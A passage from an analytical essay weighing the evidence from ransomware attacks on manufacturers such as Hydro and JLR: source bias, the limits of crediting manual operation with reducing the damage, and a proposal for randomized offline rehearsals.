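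The published cases are also a very small share of the total. Lee reports that the security firm Intel 471 recorded 1,379 ransomware and data-extortion incidents in manufacturing between January and October 2026. The true number may be far higher. In BNN Bloomberg's *Cyberattacks hit global companies from factory floors to IPO* (2026), Nobuo Miwa, president of the Japanese security company S&J, says that "only a tiny fraction" of what happens becomes public. S&J sells protection against attacks, as does Sophos, whose survey 황 cites. In that survey, 58 per cent of manufacturers hit by ransomware recovered fully within a week. If that is typical, Hydro and JLR are unusually severe cases, and lessons from them may not apply to ordinary ones.

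Many of the details come from people with an interest in the story. Briggs's article appeared on the website of Microsoft, which helped Hydro recover and sells security services. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority is a public body, but its article relies on interviews with two Hydro managers. These sources are probably reliable on facts such as which plants stopped, and several of them agree. They are less reliable on causes, because when a manager says that a plant kept running thanks to its ring binder, nobody has checked whether it also had simpler products or fewer new orders that week.

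Jeffries and colleagues conclude that manual operation and offline documents were critical to reducing the damage at Hydro. This is very plausible, since a plant without access to its orders cannot make anything. But a company cannot use the record to estimate how much output to expect from keeping manual controls, printing orders or training operators, because there is no comparison group and the plants that had these things differed in other ways from those that did not. The smelters did well and the extrusion plants did badly mainly because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while an extrusion plant changes its product with every order.

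Rehearsals could supply some of the missing evidence. Jeffries and colleagues recommend practising for partial and complete IT failures, including exercises in which operators lose their screens or control of the equipment. Hydro had practised for a cyberattack, although not for one this large. A company with 20 similar plants could choose ten at random to receive printed orders and manual training, then have every plant work for one shift without the network. It would count the correct orders shipped, the mistakes, and the hours needed to update the records afterwards. A planned shift without computers is easier than a surprise lasting a month, so the results would show the best a plant could expect to do in a real attack.

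In most of these recoveries, people replaced information that had disappeared. Hammer's staff at Cressona, for example, had no computer answers to question. Such recoveries do not measure how well people catch a machine's mistakes, and neither would a rehearsal.
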